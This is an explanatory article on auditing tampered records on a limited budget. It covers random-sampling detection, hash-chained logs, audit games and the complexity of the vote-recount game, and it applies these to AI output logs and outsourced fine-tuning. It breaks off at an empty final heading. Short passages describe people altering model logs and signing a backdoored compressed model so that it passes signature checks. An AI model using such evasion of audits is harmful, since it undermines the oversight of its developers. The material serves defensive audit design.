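# Choosing which tampered records to re-check on a fixed budget: audit games, their computational limits, and AI logs and training data

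## Tampered records, checking budgets and games with a first mover

In an audit on a fixed budget, an auditor looks for altered records but can re-check only some of them because there are too many to check them all. Election officials face this problem when they recount ballots, and hospitals face it when they review who opened which patient's file. Developers of AI models now face it too. Suppose a developer has a million logged outputs of a language model, each stored with the input that produced it, and suspects that somebody altered some of the outputs. Running the model again on a stored input shows what the output should have been, but the developer has computing time for only ten thousand re-runs and has to choose which outputs to check.

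Each logged output is a record, and the ten thousand re-runs are the audit budget. Re-verifying a record means establishing its true value independently, whether by re-running a model, recounting ballots or asking a person to label an example from scratch. Restoring a record means putting the true value back.

Which records to re-check depends on the purpose of the checks. If the developer only wants to know whether anyone tampered with the log, finding one altered record is enough, and it hardly matters which one, because any of them would lead to an investigation. If the log is used to calculate a published figure, such as the share of outputs that break a safety rule, and the developer wants to correct that figure, the re-runs should go to the records whose restoration would change it most. Checks can also deter tampering, because an employee who expects re-runs and a penalty may leave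 the log alone. For deterrence, the checks should cover the records where tampering would benefit the employee most, even if nobody has tampered with them yet.

### What a random sample finds

With no clue to where the tampering lies, the natural choice for detection is a uniform random sample. Let N be the number of records, k the number of tampered ones and s the number the auditor checks. Write C(N, s) for the number of ways to choose s things out of N. Every one of those C(N, s) samples is equally likely, and C(N−k, s) of them avoid all the tampered records. The chance of hitting at least one is therefore

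1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s).

The formula has long been used in election auditing, where the records are usually precincts. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest) credits earlier authors with it and adds approximations that an official can compute on a pocket calculator. The formula also applies unchanged to AI records. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies it to the steps of a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) that a client bought from an outside provider.

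For the developer's log, N is 1,000,000 and s is 10,000, so any single tampered record has a 99% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all k tampered records is very close to 0.99^k. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) estimates the sample needed for 95% confidence as N(1 − e^(−3/k)), which the last column below uses.

| Tampered records (k) | Chance that 10,000 re-runs hit at least one | Tampered records in the sample, on average | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
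|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 950,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 29,600 |
| 300 | 95% | 3 | 9,950 |

The row for 300 illustrates the Rule of Three. An auditor who checks enough records to expect three bad ones will find at least one about 95% of the time. Aslam and his co-authors use this rule to argue against laws that always fix the sample at 1%, because such a sample is adequate only when about 300 or more records are bad, and an attacker has good reason to corrupt fewer. They assume that the attacker corrupts only as many records as the goal requires, so the auditor must first work out that number.

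In an election, the margin of victory helps determine how many precincts someone must tamper with to change the result. If nobody would dare to shift more than a fifth of the votes in a precinct, overturning a 1% margin in a county of 400 equal precincts takes at least ten bad precincts, and a random sample of 103 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A log of model outputs has no margin of victory from which to calculate such a minimum. Biasing an average may require altering thousands of records, but hiding a single incident requires altering only one. A random 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including that record, and ruling out any tampering requires checking every record.

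The table also shows that a sample can reveal tampering without allowing the developer to correct most of it. With 100 tampered records, the sample has a fair chance of revealing that something is wrong, but on average it contains only one of them. A developer who restores the tampered records found in the sample still has about 99 false records in the log.

For deterrence, what counts is the attacker's expected payoff. Xia and colleagues consider an attacker who gains G if the audit misses the tampering and loses L if it does not. With P as the chance of detection, tampering has a negative expected payoff when

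L / G > (1 − P) / P.

A penalty of about 0.6 times the gain is enough at P = 63%, but at P = 1% the penalty has to exceed 99 times the gain. The condition assumes an enforceable penalty and a single act of tampering by someone who cares only about the average outcome.

Uniform sampling is also a poor deterrent when some records are worth more to the attacker than others. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), which deals with customers who share a language-model server, sets the chance of checking each target (its coverage probability) at 1 − λ/v, or at zero if that is negative, where v is the target's value to the attacker. The auditor adjusts λ until the probabilities add up to the budget. Suppose three records are worth 4, 2 and 1 to an attacker who will alter one of them, and the auditor can check one. If the auditor picks uniformly, the attacker alters the record worth 4 and expects 4 × 2/3,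 or about 2.7. The rule gives λ = 4/3, so the auditor checks the record worth 4 with probability 2/3, the record worth 2 with probability 1/3, and the record worth 1 never. The attacker now expects at most 4/3, half as much as under uniform sampling. This example uses lopsided values for illustration. In the paper's own test, with ten customers and a budget of five audits, the rule cut the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% relative to random auditing.

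When the same parties interact repeatedly, the auditor can also react to what happened earlier. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies operators who run AI models for others and put up a deposit they can lose. In one worked example, making the audit rate respond more strongly to suspicious signals cut the required rate of routine checks from 37% to 14.5%.

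All of these calculations assume that a check always tells a true record from a false one. Aslam and colleagues state this assumption openly, but they also report that machine counts and hand recounts of the same ballots in New Hampshire typically differed by 0.5 to 1 percent, enough that a small manipulation could pass as noise. Checks on computer files can also be ambiguous. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined compressed copies of language models and found that the same compression, run honestly on two differently configured machines, can produce different bytes, in which case a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

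### Sealing, and what it leaves open

The sampling formula also works only if the attacker cannot change the records after learning which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise, the attacker will restore the true values in those records, and the audit will find nothing.

Sealing meets this condition. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same fingerprint. In the simplest design, each fingerprint covers the log entry and the previous fingerprint, as in the prototype described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). Changing an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on. *VCT* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with a language model, so that an edit to any question or answer shows up when someone recomputes the fingerprints. Arranging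 the fingerprints in a tree makes large logs practical. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

With a sealed log, the developer can check every record for later edits instead of sampling, because recomputing a million fingerprints takes far less computation than re-running a model a million times. In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026), a full audit of 1,000 stored objects took about a second and a half. Across 35 full audits, all 2,205 altered objects were caught, with no false alarms. Sampling 300 of the objects detected tampering 97% of the time when ten were altered, in line with the formula, but only 30% of the time when one was.

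The protection works only if somebody other than the log's keeper holds the fingerprints, since a keeper who controls both can rewrite the log and seal it again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this objection to Amazon's CloudTrail, a logging service whose integrity checks depend on trust in Amazon, and that trust fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach promise protection only for events logged before the logging machine turned malicious, and they point out that nobody knows when that happened.

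A sealed record can still be false. In *RFC 9943*, an internet standard for public append-only logs, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues concede that such logs cannot stop a dishonest party from registering a false statement, though they make that party answerable for it later. Liu and Tsai likewise note that someone who has planted a backdoor in a compressed model can sign the file as validly as an honest publisher. Xia and colleagues tested a sealed training run by planting a false report that gave the size of an update as zero. The seal stayed intact, and only re-running the step, which gave about 0.085, exposed the report as false.

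Re-verification on a budget therefore remains necessary when someone falsified the records before sealing, or when nobody sealed them in time.

### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) moves first, and another (the follower) sees the move and replies. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A player's best response is the move that serves them best, given what the other has done. A player with a mixed strategy picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities, for example by checking record A with probability one half and record B otherwise.

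An example with two records and one check shows why the order of moves matters. If the auditor announces a check of record A, the attacker's best response is to alter record B, and the audit never catches the change. If the auditor instead announces that a coin toss will decide which record to check, the attacker has at most a 50% chance of escape. If the auditor waits until after the attack and can see which record changed, the audit always catches the attacker.

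When a guard patrols, the defender moves first, because someone plans the patrol before the attack and the attacker may study the plan. Security planners therefore randomize, so that even an attacker who knows the probabilities can't predict the result of the draw. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, treat internal audits in the same way, with the auditor committing to a set of probabilities and the employee responding. They argue that an audit plan, like a good cipher, should work even when everyone knows it.

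In a recount, the attacker moves first and the defender responds. *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with sending observers to polling stations, where an attacker can see which stations have no observer and strike there. A party that demands recounts acts after the fraud and, in the paper's model, knows exactly which districts the attacker changed. It doesn't need to randomize, because the attacker has already acted and can't exploit a predictable choice.

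Acting later helps only someone who has learned something by then. The developer with the million outputs checks the log after the attack but does not know which records changed, and an attacker who guessed the selection rule beforehand has already avoided it, so in practice the developer is in the leader's position. The protocol of Xia and colleagues reflects this. The parties fix the sampling rule before training starts, and nobody draws the random numbers until the provider has finished training and sealed the records. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a related result for people who may misreport their circumstances to obtain a benefit. Under the paper's assumptions, an auditor who sees the reports before setting the audit probabilities, but does not know who lied, does no better than one who sets them in advance.

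### What "hard to compute" means

A computer can draw a random sample quickly, but finding the best set of records to restore can be much harder, even for a defender who knows which ones are false. If an attacker has altered 50 districts and the defender can recount ten, there are about ten billion sets to choose from. The choices also interact, because restoring one district may move votes from the attacker's candidate to another candidate who should also lose.

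Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For many problems, nobody knows a fast way to find a solution, but there is a fast way to check a proposed one. Choosing which districts to recount is such a problem. Given a list of ten districts, anyone can restore their counts, add up the votes and see who wins. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are fast to check, and NP-complete if its own solutions are also fast to check. Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether a limited number of recounts can put a given candidate in office is NP-complete.

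The attacker must determine whether any attack succeeds against every recount within the defender's budget. Even checking a proposed attack is difficult, because it means accounting for all the defender's possible replies. Such problems belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, and the hardest among them are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Researchers believe that these are harder than NP-complete problems. One version of the attacker's problem in the recount game is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

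Some hard problems become manageable when one feature of the input, called a parameter, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the parameter. One of the recount algorithms of Elkind and colleagues does not meet this standard when the parameter is the number of candidates. For n voters and m candidates, its running time grows like n^(m+2), so 1,000 voters require about 10^15 steps with three candidates and 10^36 with ten. An algorithm that took 2^m × n² steps would meet the standard and would need about a billion steps for 1,000 voters and ten candidates.

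A problem is not computationally hard just because one player moves first. In the benefit audits that Das and colleagues study, sometimes no plan is optimal, but their algorithm gets as close to the optimum as the auditor likes, in time that grows with the square of the number of possible reports.

Hardness results also concern worst cases. NP-hardness means that no known method is fast on every input, but the slow inputs may be rare or common. For example, the proof for recounts with three candidates relies on allowing astronomically large vote counts, which real districts do not have. However, the attacker in an audit writes part of the input and could in principle aim for an unusually difficult case. Such an attack would also have to win, and Elkind and colleagues show that finding a winning attack is itself NP-hard in general.

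## The vote-recount game: choosing which records to restore

In the recount game of Elkind and colleagues, the defender knows which records are false and what their true values are, and only has to decide which ones to restore. Most auditors have to find the false records first. Leaving out that search isolates the defender's choice, which is hard to compute even on its own.

The records are the vote counts of electoral districts, and restoring one means recounting its ballots. Recounts sometimes change who wins. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, a recount revealed that officials had wrongly rejected 953 absentee ballots, and Al Franken took the seat. Recounts are also expensive. The Democratic Party paid $730,000 for a manual recount of the 2004 race for governor in Washington State, and in 2016 the fee to start a recount of the presidential vote in Wisconsin was $3.5 million. A party that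 can't afford to recount every district has to choose which ones to recount.

### Budgets, counts and two voting rules

The election has n voters, m candidates and k districts. Write vᵢ for the list of true vote counts in district i, one number per candidate, and ṽᵢ for the reported counts. The attacker moves first, picking at most B_A districts and rewriting their counts so that a favoured candidate, p, will win. A rewritten district must keep its total number of votes, and each district has its own limit on how many votes the attacker can change. The defender sees what the attacker did and restores at most B_D of the altered districts. Each recounted district uses one unit of the defender's budget, whether it has 50 voters or 50,000. If B_D ≥ B_A, the defender can restore every altered district, so the interesting cases are those with B_D < B_A.

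Elkind and colleagues consider two ways of picking a winner. Under the total-votes rule, which many US states use to elect governors, the candidate with the most votes wins, and districts only collect ballots. Under the district rule, which resembles a US presidential election, the candidate with the most votes in a district receives that district's weight, and the candidate with the highest total weight wins. A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties.

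The defender wants the eventual winner to have as much true support as possible. This aim is broader than restoring the true winner, as an example from the paper shows. Two districts have 7 voters each, all for candidate a, and three districts have 3 voters each, all for candidate b. The attacker gives all 14 of a's votes to p, and the defender can restore one district. Under the total-votes rule, restoring one of a's districts leaves a with 7 votes, b with 9 and p with 7. The winner is b rather than a, but the defender prefers this to a win for p, because b has 9 true votes and p has none. Under the district rule, each large district has a weight of 49 and each small one has a weight of 9. The same restoration then leaves a and p with 49 each and b with 27, so p wins if the tie-breaking order favours p.

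Both players know all the true counts, an assumption that Elkind and colleagues concede is not entirely realistic. They argue that independent polls can give fairly accurate figures for each district, and that statistical audits can establish whether someone tampered with a district's votes. A defender who knows the truth from a poll still needs a recount, because only a recount changes the official tally. Someone auditing an AI system's records seldom knows the true contents in advance.

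The computational problem is to decide, given the true counts, the reported counts, the budget B_D and a candidate a, whether the defender can make candidate a win. A defender who can solve this problem can also find the best attainable winner by checking candidates from most to least true support and stopping at the first who can win.

### Four altered districts

In one example election under the total-votes rule, the attacker altered four districts, changing votes for b to votes for p in two of them and votes for p to votes for b in the other two. An attacker who supports p would have little obvious reason to move votes to b, but the model allows it.

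| Districts | True votes (a / b / p) | Reported votes (a / b / p) |
|---|---|---|
| All untouched districts together | 23 / 10 / 12 | 23 / 10 / 12 |
| Ten-vote district | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| Two-vote district | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Four-vote district | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 / 0 |
| Six-vote district | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Total | 23 / 22 / 22 | 23 / 20 / 24 |

Candidate a truly won by one vote, and the reported count puts p ahead by one. The defender can afford up to three recounts.

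The only restoration that works is that of the two-vote district, the smallest alteration. It leaves b and p with 22 votes each, and a wins with 23. Starting with the largest alteration seems sensible, but restoring the ten-vote district gives b 30 votes and elects b. Restoring the four-vote or the six-vote district only adds to p's lead.

Restoring any two or three districts doesn't make candidate a the winner either. The closest pair, the ten-vote and six-vote districts, leaves b with 24 votes to a's 23. Restoring the ten-vote, six-vote and four-vote districts uses the whole budget and leaves the totals exactly as the attacker reported them, because the three corrections cancel out. Restoring all four districts would make a the winner, but it exceeds the budget. A defender who starts with the two-vote district and then spends the rest of the budget on more recounts will lose the correct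 result again.

If each vote moved from b to p counts as +1 and each vote moved from p to b counts as −1, the four alterations are +10, +2, −4 and −6. If the alterations that the defender leaves in place sum to s, then a has 23 votes, b has 22 − s and p has 22 + s. Since s is always even, any value except zero gives b or p at least 24 votes. So a wins only if s is zero, which happens only when the defender leaves no alterations in place or leaves just +10, −4 and −6.

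### Why three candidates are enough

Finding numbers that cancel is an old problem in computer science, called Subset Sum. The task is to decide whether some non-empty selection from a list of positive and negative integers adds up to zero. Subset Sum is NP-complete. Elkind and colleagues prove that recounting is hard by turning any Subset Sum list into an election, a technique called reduction. The four-district example is the election this reduction produces from the list 5, 1, −2, −3.

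The construction first drops any zeros from the list and, if necessary, flips all the signs to make the sum positive. Each positive integer x becomes a district in which the attacker moved 2x votes from b to p, and each negative integer x becomes one in which the attacker moved 2|x| votes from p to b. Let y be twice the sum of all the absolute values, which is 22 in the example. Additional untouched districts bring the true totals to y votes each for b and p and y + 1 for a. The defender's budget is one less than the number of altered districts.

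Whatever the defender restores, b and p have 2y votes in total, and each has an even number. Unless they tie, one of them has at least y + 2 votes and beats a. They tie only if the unrestored districts' integers sum to zero, and the budget guarantees that at least one district stays unrestored. The defender can therefore restore a as the winner exactly when the original list has a nonempty subset that sums to zero. A fast method for choosing recounts would also solve Subset Sum quickly, and hence every other NP-complete problem.

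The proof applies only when the input writes numbers compactly, in binary or decimal digits, and this condition matters in practice. Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. A vote count of a million takes seven decimal digits, but it takes a million strokes in unary, a notation that represents each number by that many strokes. With unary input, a method whose running time grows with the number of votes therefore counts as fast. Subset Sum is hard only in the compact notation. Its hard cases need integers so large that different selections rarely have the same sum. An election with 100 districts and 10,000 voters has about 10³⁰ possible selections of districts but only some 20,000 possible values of s. An enormous number of selections must therefore share each value on average, so a method can keep track of the values instead of the selections.

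The problem can still be hard when the numbers are small. Elkind and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even with numbers written in unary, if the number of candidates can grow. This proof starts from a different problem: given a collection of three-element sets, choose some of them so that every element appears in exactly one chosen set. In the election, each element becomes a rival who is one vote ahead of candidate a in the reported count. Each set becomes an altered district in which the attacker gave two extra votes to each of its three rivals, taking them from a candidate who has no chance of winning.

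Suppose there are six rivals, numbered 1 to 6, and the defender can restore two districts. One altered district inflated the votes of rivals 1, 2 and 3, another inflated those of 3, 4 and 5, and a third inflated those of 4, 5 and 6. Each restoration pulls three rivals below candidate a, so two restorations can pull down all six only if they have no rival in common. The first and third districts meet this condition. A defender who starts with the second can't finish, because no single district inflated 1, 2 and 6. The answer is easy to find with six rivals, but no fast method is known for hundreds of rivals and thousands of overlapping districts, even though each alteration is only a few votes.

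Both results also hold for the district rule when districts have different weights. The Subset Sum proof works almost unchanged, because everyone in an altered district votes for the same candidate, and each district can have a weight equal to its number of voters. For small weights, Elkind and colleagues use another NP-complete problem, which is to find a given number of points in a network with no two linked. The table below lists what they prove about the defender's choice.

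| Voting rule | Candidates | Numbers | Defender's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes, or districts with different weights | Two | Any size | Fast, by a greedy method |
| Total votes, or districts with different weights | Three | Compact notation, so possibly huge | NP-complete |
| Total votes, or districts with different weights | Any fixed number | Unary, so moderate | Fast, by dynamic programming |
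| Total votes, or districts with different weights | No limit | Unary, so moderate | NP-complete |
| Districts with equal weights | No limit | Any size | Fast, by a network-flow method |

### Cases with a fast method

With two candidates, a and p, each restoration changes a's lead by a fixed amount, whatever else the defender restores. The defender can therefore sort the altered districts by that amount and restore the most helpful ones until the budget runs out or no helpful district remains. This method is called greedy because it always takes the best-looking next step, and with two candidates it is optimal. With a third candidate it is no longer always optimal, because a restoration can improve a's position against one rival and worsen it against the other, as the ten-vote district does.

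For any number of candidates, Elkind and colleagues give a method based on dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and stores the answers in a table for use in larger ones. Number the districts from 1 to k. Let u be a list of possible vote totals, one for each candidate. The table entry T(i, j, u) is true if restoring at most j of the first i districts can produce exactly the totals u. The reported totals need no restorations, so their entries are always true. Any other totals are out of reach when i or j is zero. Every remaining entry follows from the rule

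T(i, j, u) = T(i − 1, j, u) or T(i − 1, j − 1, u − vᵢ + ṽᵢ).

The two parts correspond to the defender's two options for district i. If the defender leaves it alone, the earlier districts must already produce u. If the defender restores it, this adds vᵢ − ṽᵢ to the totals, so the earlier districts must produce the totals from before that change with one fewer restoration. If those totals contain a negative number or one greater than n, the second part is false. In the four-district example, if the ten-vote district is number 1 and the two-vote district is number 2, then T(2, 1, (23, 22, 22)) is true, because undoing the restoration of district 2 gives (23, 20, 24), the reported totals. Once the table is complete, the defender searches the true entries for totals that make a the winner.

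Filling in the table takes time proportional to k · B_D · (n + 1)ᵐ. For 100 districts, ten recounts, 10,000 voters and three candidates, that is 100 × 10 × 10¹², or about 10¹⁵ entries. Trying every set of up to ten districts would take about 2 × 10¹³ trials, a fiftieth as many, so brute force is faster for an election of this size even though the table method is fast in the theoretical sense.

The table can be made much smaller, however. The attacker can't change the total number of votes, so the totals of two candidates determine the third, which reduces 10¹² possible lists of totals to 10⁸. The defender can also store just the smallest number of restorations that produces each list of totals, instead of a separate entry for each value of j. That leaves about 10¹⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. With three candidates and realistic vote counts, the defender can therefore find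 the best recounts despite the NP-completeness result. These reductions help little with ten candidates, where about 10³⁶ lists of totals remain.

When all districts have equal weight, the defender's problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of candidates. Elkind and colleagues show this by treating each district as a voter whom the defender can bribe. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski 2007) studies elections in which each voter can charge a different price for each change of vote, and gives a polynomial-time method for finding the cheapest set of bribes that makes a chosen candidate win. In the recount version, moving an altered district to its true winner has a price of 1, and any other change has a price above the budget. The defender can then make a given candidate win with B_D recounts exactly when a briber can do so with a budget of B_D.

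Faliszewski's method models votes as flow through a network. Each voter sends one unit to a candidate, at no cost if that candidate already has the vote and at the stated price otherwise. For each possible winning score K, the method limits every candidate to K units, so nobody can overtake a candidate who reaches K. It also adds a very high charge to each unit that goes to anyone but the chosen candidate, so the minimum-cost flow gives the chosen candidate as many votes as the limits allow. Well-known algorithms find minimum-cost flows quickly.

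The method depends on the districts having equal weights. A flow could split a district of weight 5, sending two units to one candidate and three to another, but the whole district has to go to one candidate. Faliszewski proves that the bribery problem becomes NP-complete with weighted voters, even when each voter has a single vote. The total-votes rule raises the same difficulty, since one recount moves a block of votes, possibly to and from several candidates at once. For audits in general, this means choosing which records to restore is easy when each record is one equal vote for one option, and can be hard when records carry different amounts or affect several scores together.

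### A small budget does not make the choice easy

Defenders usually have small budgets, so a method that is slow only for large budgets would still be useful. Trying every set of districts is practical only when the budget is very small. With 100 altered districts, a defender who can recount two has 4,950 pairs to try, which a computer can do quickly. Five recounts mean about 75 million sets, and ten mean about 17 trillion. With 1,000 altered districts, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. The budget appears in the exponent of the running time, so each additional recount multiplies the work by a factor that depends on the number of districts. A fixed-parameter tractable method would avoid this, because its running time would be a polynomial in the size of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the budget.

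In *A Parameterized Perspective on Attacking and Defending Elections*, Gowda, Misra and Patel (2020) give strong evidence that no such method exists. They prove that, with the budget as the parameter, the defender's problem is W[2]-hard in one version and W[1]-hard in another. W[1] and W[2] are classes of problems, and W[2] contains W[1], so a W[2]-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in either class. A fixed-parameter tractable method for a problem that is hard for one of these classes would yield such a method for every problem in that class, which researchers believe is impossible.

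The W[2] result starts from Dominating Set, the problem of deciding whether a given number of points in a network can be chosen so that every other point is directly linked to a chosen one. For example, a town might need to know whether it can place five fire stations so that every neighbourhood either has a station or borders one that does. Dominating Set is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of chosen points.

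The reduction gives each point of the network a rival candidate and an altered district. In each point's district, the attacker added votes for that point's rival and for the rivals of all its neighbours. The votes in untouched districts are set so that every rival narrowly leads candidate a in the reported count, but falls behind if it loses the extra votes from any one district. Restoring a district therefore puts the rivals of its point and that point's neighbours behind a. The defender can make candidate a win with B_D recounts exactly when some B_D points dominate the network. Because the recount budget equals the size limit in Dominating Set, a method that was fast for small budgets would also find small dominating sets quickly.

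This construction needs as many rivals as the network has points, all within a few votes of candidate a. No ordinary election has that many close rivals. The construction does not affect three-candidate races, where the table works for moderate vote counts. It matters more for tallies with hundreds of competing options, where one false record can raise many scores at once.

The problem is easy to solve when few districts are altered, whatever the budget. The defender can ignore untouched districts, because restoring them changes nothing. With 20 altered districts, that leaves about a million possible sets, which a computer can try in a moment. So the hard cases have many altered districts, too many possible totals for a table, and a budget large enough to make trying every set too slow.

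### The choice as an integer program

In practice, a defender facing a hard choice would probably use a general-purpose solver for integer programs, which are lists of linear conditions on variables that must take whole-number values. Such solvers are widely available, and the recount problem can be written as an integer program directly from its definitions.

Give each altered district i a variable xᵢ that is 1 if the defender restores the district and 0 otherwise. Let L_c be a's lead over rival c in the reported count, which is negative if c is ahead. Restoring district i changes that lead by

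g_ic = (vᵢₐ − v_ic) − (ṽᵢₐ − ṽ_ic),

where vᵢₐ and v_ic are the true votes of a and c in district i, and ṽᵢₐ and ṽ_ic are the reported ones. The defender then looks for values of xᵢ such that

L_c + Σᵢ g_ic xᵢ ≥ t_c for every rival c, and Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ B_D.

Here t_c is 0 if the tie-breaking order favours a over c, and 1 otherwise. The program has one yes/no variable per altered district, one condition per rival and one condition for the budget. For the district rule, the defender replaces vote counts with weights. If some recounts cost more than others, the budget condition can add up costs instead of counting districts.

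In the four-district example, let S = 10x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ − 6x₄, with the altered districts numbered in the order of the table. Candidate a has a reported lead of 3 over b and trails p by 1. If a loses ties, the two conditions are 3 − S ≥ 1 and S − 1 ≥ 1, so S must be exactly 2. The only ways to get this are to restore the two-vote district alone or to restore all four districts, which the budget rules out.

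Exact equations are awkward for branch and bound, the usual solving method. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve. If the solution contains a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with that variable at 0 and one with it at 1, and repeats the process in each. It discards any case that has no solution even with fractions. In the example, fractions allow x₁ = 0.2, which would mean restoring a fifth of the ten-vote district. That solution satisfies every condition, but it doesn't help determine which whole districts to restore. If most cases have fractional solutions like this, the solver can discard few of them and has to examine a very large number.

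The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. According to *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021), all the leading solvers for such programs use branch and bound, and for some classes of random programs, the number of cases will, with good probability, grow only polynomially. *Branch-and-Bound Solves Random Binary IPs in Polytime* (2020) reports a result of this kind for programs with yes/no variables. Recount programs are not random, however, because the attacker chooses the reported counts.

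A problem called Market Split gives the clearest warning that even small instances can be very hard for branch and bound. A company wants to divide its retailers between two divisions so that the demand for each product splits in a prescribed way. Each retailer is a yes/no variable and each product is an exact equation. Cornuéjols and Dawande proposed the problem as a test for integer-programming software (*Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration*, 2025). *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty. In its benchmark, setting every variable to one half satisfies each equation to within half a unit, so the fractional solution gives almost no guidance. The paper uses a more specialised method, which searches a regular grid of whole-number solutions for one that contains only zeros and ones. With a day on two processor cores for each instance,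 this method solved between 130 and 133 of the 156 benchmark instances per run.

An attacker could in principle build a Market Split puzzle into an election. The Subset Sum construction uses two rivals to enforce one exact equation, so six equations need twelve rivals besides a. Fifty variables become fifty altered districts, and one more altered district sets the targets. If the puzzle's numbers are below 100, each candidate needs only about 5,000 votes. A table of all possible totals would still have more than 10⁴⁰ entries, so the table method could not solve this recount problem even though the vote counts are modest. At least one other method could, since Verma and colleagues note that the 2025 paper's grid search had already solved every benchmark instance with up to 100 variables.

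Such an election would also be strange, with twelve rivals tied one vote behind the true winner. Larger margins make the defender's task easier. In the four-district example, a truly led by one vote, so the remaining alterations had to cancel exactly. If a had truly led both rivals by 101 votes, the remaining alterations could favour either rival by up to 100 votes and a would still win. A solver could then aim for a range of sums instead of a single one.

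Nobody appears to have published a test of solvers on recount problems, with either real or invented election data. The closest experiments are on games where the defender moves first. *Optimal defense against election control by deleting voter groups* (Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2018) studies a defender who chooses which polling places to guard before an attacker deletes all the votes from some of them. Finding either side's best response is NP-complete in that game too. Yin and colleagues wrote both problems as integer programs, added faster approximate methods, and found that the combination could handle realistic cases in synthetic and real data. They also point out that people often solve large instances of NP-hard problems in practice. *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* (Dey, Misra and colleagues, 2019) reports that two greedy methods for a related guarding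 problem performed well on reasonable voting patterns.

These encouraging results don't settle whether approximation works for recounts. A guard prevents a loss of votes, whereas a recount moves votes between candidates and can hand the win to the wrong one, as recounting the ten-vote district did. There are also few approximate methods for recounts. Elkind and colleagues offer a greedy one with a guarantee, but only against attackers who move votes only to their own candidate. Faliszewski's method gets as close as desired to the cheapest bribe for weighted voters, but it assumes that a voter will switch to any candidate for the same price, whereas a recount can only return a district to its true winner. In 2020, Gowda and colleagues called for approximation algorithms and tests on real election data, but no later work seems to have supplied either for the general recount problem.

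## The vote-recount game: the attacker's problem and simpler tampering

The attacker in the recount game moves first and has to plan for a defender who will see every change. Even if the attacker puts p ahead in the reported count, a recount within the defender's budget may restore a candidate with more true support. Elkind and colleagues call an attack winning if p is still elected after the defender's best reply, and they study how hard it is to tell whether a winning attack exists.

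### A plan that survives every recount

The attacker must decide whether they can rewrite at most B_A districts so that no candidate the defender prefers to p wins, whichever districts, up to B_D of them, the defender recounts. p must also win after at least one of those recounts, or with no recount, but the attacker can work out which while choosing the attack. Checking a proposed attack means ruling out every recount, which is as hard as the defender's own NP-complete choice. The attacker's problem is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of deciding whether some move beats every reply.

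The same kind of question arises when the defender moves first. In *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery* (2020), the defender rewards some voters so that the attacker can't bribe them, and must choose them so that no bribery within the attacker's budget succeeds. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) argues that we should expect many problems with this structure to be complete for Σ₂ᵖ or for the next class up. Few had been proved complete before that paper, which adds more than 70.

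For the recount game, the attacker's difficulty depends on the voting rule and on whether the defender can afford any recounts at all.

| Voting rule | Attacker's problem | Attacker's problem if the defender has no budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | NP-hard, possibly Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Districts with different weights | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Districts with equal weights | NP-complete | Fast |

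The Σ₂ᵖ-completeness result holds even with only three candidates, but it relies on writing the weights in compact notation, so they can be huge. When the weights are written in unary, Elkind and colleagues prove only that the attacker's problem is NP-hard. With equal weights, the problem is in NP because the defender's best recount is easy to find, so an attacker can quickly check whether a proposed attack would survive it.

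Under the total-votes rule, the attacker's problem is NP-hard even if the defender can't recount anything. The proof again uses Subset Sum. In the election it constructs, candidates a and b have equal support and p has a single vote. The attacker can rewrite ℓ districts, but even giving p every vote in ℓ of the largest ones leaves p with just over a third of the total. That is enough to win only if a and b split the rest exactly evenly. Some of the large districts lean towards a and others towards b, so the attacker has to choose districts whose leanings cancel.

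This difficulty disappears if the attacker can tamper with one more district. The construction includes ℓ − 1 large districts that a and b share equally. An attacker with a budget of ℓ + 1 can tamper with all of those and any two other large districts, and p then wins whatever the numbers in the puzzle are.

### Numbers that must not cancel

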